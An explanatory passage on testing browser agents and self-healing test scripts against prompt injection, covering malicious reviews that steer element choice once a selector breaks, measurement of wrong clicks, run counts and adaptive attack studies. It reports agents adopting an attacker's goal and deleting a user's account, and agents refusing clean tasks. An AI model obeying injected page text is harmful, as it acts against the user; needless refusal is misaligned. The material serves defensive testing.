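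Testing tools often repair failing tests. Playwright's "healer" agent repeats the failed steps, looks for an equivalent element, suggests a change to the locator and runs the test again. It ends with a passing test, or skips the test if it judges that the site's feature is broken. Teams should therefore investigate skipped tests for possible faults in the site.

Momentic's *Auto-healing* describes how a commercial testing service repairs tests in two stages. During a run, a model replaces a missing target with an element that fits the original description. If the run passes and meets the conditions for caching, the service saves that element for later runs. After a failed run, a separate agent can rewrite the test and propose the change for review, or commit it directly to an unprotected branch. If the repair fails, the service still reports success to the system that runs the tests under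 the "Warn" setting, but reports an error under "Fail". The nightly test should use "Fail" and require a review of every proposed change.

Repairing a locator without a model keeps the page's text from acting as an instruction, but the repair can still pick the wrong element. SHAFT, a test automation framework, can require a minimum confidence and a clear lead over the next candidate, and it acts only if exactly one element passes. Requiring a lead prevents the tool from acting on near-ties, but in the Similo example "Last Page" clearly beat "Next Page". *Tiered locator healing*, the documentation of another repair tool, warns that a confident match can still be the wrong field. That tool uses similarity only to rank candidates, and a model chooses among the top eight.

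### The fallback needs its own rule

A script with a fixed selector and automatic repair is only as safe as the repair step. While `#next` works, a reviewer's text has no effect on the click. Once the selector breaks, the model reads the page to find the element again, and the reviewer's text may influence which one it chooses.

A reviewer can plant a review and wait, possibly for months, until the shop redesigns its buttons and breaks the selector. Someone whose script runs on the page could break the selector themselves by removing the button's id, then supply text for the model to read.

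The permission to repair should therefore depend on the action:

- **Reading or paging:** a model may choose a replacement from a restricted part of the page. The harness should log the choice and use it for that run only.
- **Testing one's own site:** the run fails, and a model may propose a new selector for a person to review.
- **Paying, sending or deleting:** the program stops. A person either finishes the task or approves a new selector before the next run.

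Even where repair is allowed, the program should repeat only the search for the element. Browserbase advises developers to retry `observe` but never `act`, because a failed `act` may already have clicked, submitted or paid before the error appeared. If the selector matched nothing, no click took place, but if the call timed out after the click, the action may have taken effect.

### What a test should record

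Before the first run, the tester lists the acceptable elements for each step and any that the program must never touch. If the task is to summarize reviews, for example, "Next Page" is acceptable and "Buy Now" is forbidden. The tester must keep the list outside the page so that neither the model nor an attacker can use it.

Each task then needs a clean page and an attacked one that are otherwise identical. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 such pairs, most of them with injections found on live websites. They also checked that each injection survived conversion to text, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. A tester should also check that each injection survives in the harness's own list, since an agent hasn't resisted an attack that its model never received. In Iqbal's test, for example, INTACT's planner never reached the attack on 60 of the 1,091 pages.

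The test should measure what the browser did, because a model's words can overstate or understate an attack's success. In the WebMirage tests, a picture could change a model's explanation without changing the click. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but follow the same injection during a task.

According to Browserbase's *Stagehand*, the tool returns the selector of each action it performed, which helps identify the element it acted on. The same selector may match a different element a moment later, so the harness should also save the element's role, name and frame at the time of the click. For purchases, the test shop's order log is even better evidence.

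Zhang and colleagues used page addresses, agent actions and server logs to distinguish whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, or completed the harmful action. Which model looks more vulnerable can depend on the outcome measured. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues tried to make a forum agent delete the user's account, with five runs per model. GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in all five runs but deleted the account in only one, while GPT-4.1 adopted it in four and deleted the account in all four. Five runs are too few to rank the models, but the results show why combining these outcomes into one score would be misleading.

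Tests should also count wrong clicks, refusals and completed tasks separately. An agent that refuses everything never clicks the wrong button, so a low attack success rate means little without the number of clean tasks the agent completed. Refusing may be the right response to an attacked page but is a failure to do the task on the clean copy.

A generous definition of success can also hide wrong clicks. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi, 2026) reported 93% success for test scripts written by a model, counting a script as successful if at least 80% of its steps worked. A ten-step script could therefore press "Buy Now" by mistake and still count as a success. When every step had to work, the success rate fell to 71%.

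### How many runs are enough

A small error rate per click adds up over a long task. If each click has probability *p* of hitting the wrong element and the clicks are independent, the chance of at least one wrong click in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5% and 20 steps, the chance of at least one error in a task is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, if errors are independent. Errors are often related, for instance when the same confusing menu appears at every step. The chance then lies between 0.5%, if all the errors fall in the same tasks, and 10%, if no task has more than one.

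A targeting method that makes no wrong clicks in a test may still make them in use. If its true wrong-click rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate, roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 runs without a wrong click, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%.

The table combines the two calculations, treating each run as one click.

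| Wrong-click rate per step | Chance of at least one in 20 steps | Error-free runs needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | About 300 |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | About 600 |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | About 3,000 |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | About 6,000 |

Few developers will run 6,000 trials for every step, which is another reason to protect payments with fixed checks rather than rely on a good test score. The runs also need to cover different pages, because 300 repeats on one shop's page provide little evidence about another shop.

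Running each attack only once is especially misleading. The attack failed against Iqbal's whole-page planner on 294 of 1,091 pages. When Iqbal reran 20 of those cases twice each, the attack succeeded at least once in 18 and both times in 11. The success rate in the reruns was 29 of 40, or 72.5%, almost the same as the 73.1% across all the pages, so the planner's apparent resistance on those pages was mostly luck.

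If the sample is typical, about 97% of the attacks would succeed at least once in three runs. A sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error, and Iqbal had told the model to obey injected instructions, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary agents. Repeated attempts still make an attack on ordinary agents more likely to succeed at least once, and a malicious review on a popular product gets another attempt with every agent that reads it.

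Scripts that replay selectors need fewer repeat runs because the same DOM gives the same match, but timing can still vary. Pasupuleti and colleagues saw results fluctuate by 15% between runs of identical code, mainly because of network delays and the time their test machines took to start.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks written without seeing how this particular agent responds, while a real attacker can try an attack, watch it fail and rewrite it.

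Chen and colleagues automated that process. Their system runs the agent in a sandbox, checks which parts of the attacker's goal remain unmet, and uses the agent's behaviour to revise the injection. It can change the injection's wording, formatting or position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The original injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. After revision, they succeeded on an average of 78.79% of tasks, and on up to 95.41% for one agent.

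Agents with added defences were still vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. The attacks completed their harmful action in about 92% of cases on average, both against agents that click by coordinates and against those that choose from a list.

Syros and colleagues found a similar gap with older models, where adapted attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and fixed templates in 20%. They selected goals for which their method had already found a working attack, which favours the adapted attacks.

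Resistance to attack also depends on the number of attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. A test report should therefore state what the attacker knew and how many attempts they were allowed. Anyone can practise against a publicly sold browser agent, but an outsider may never be able to query a company's private script.

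To adapt an attack to a stored selector, the tester changes the markup rather than the wording. The tester can add a duplicate id, insert an element into the pager, move the id to another button, and cover the real button, checking each time that the script stops. If the script can fall back on a model, the tester should also break the selector deliberately and rerun the attacked pages, because the model never has to choose an element while the selector works.
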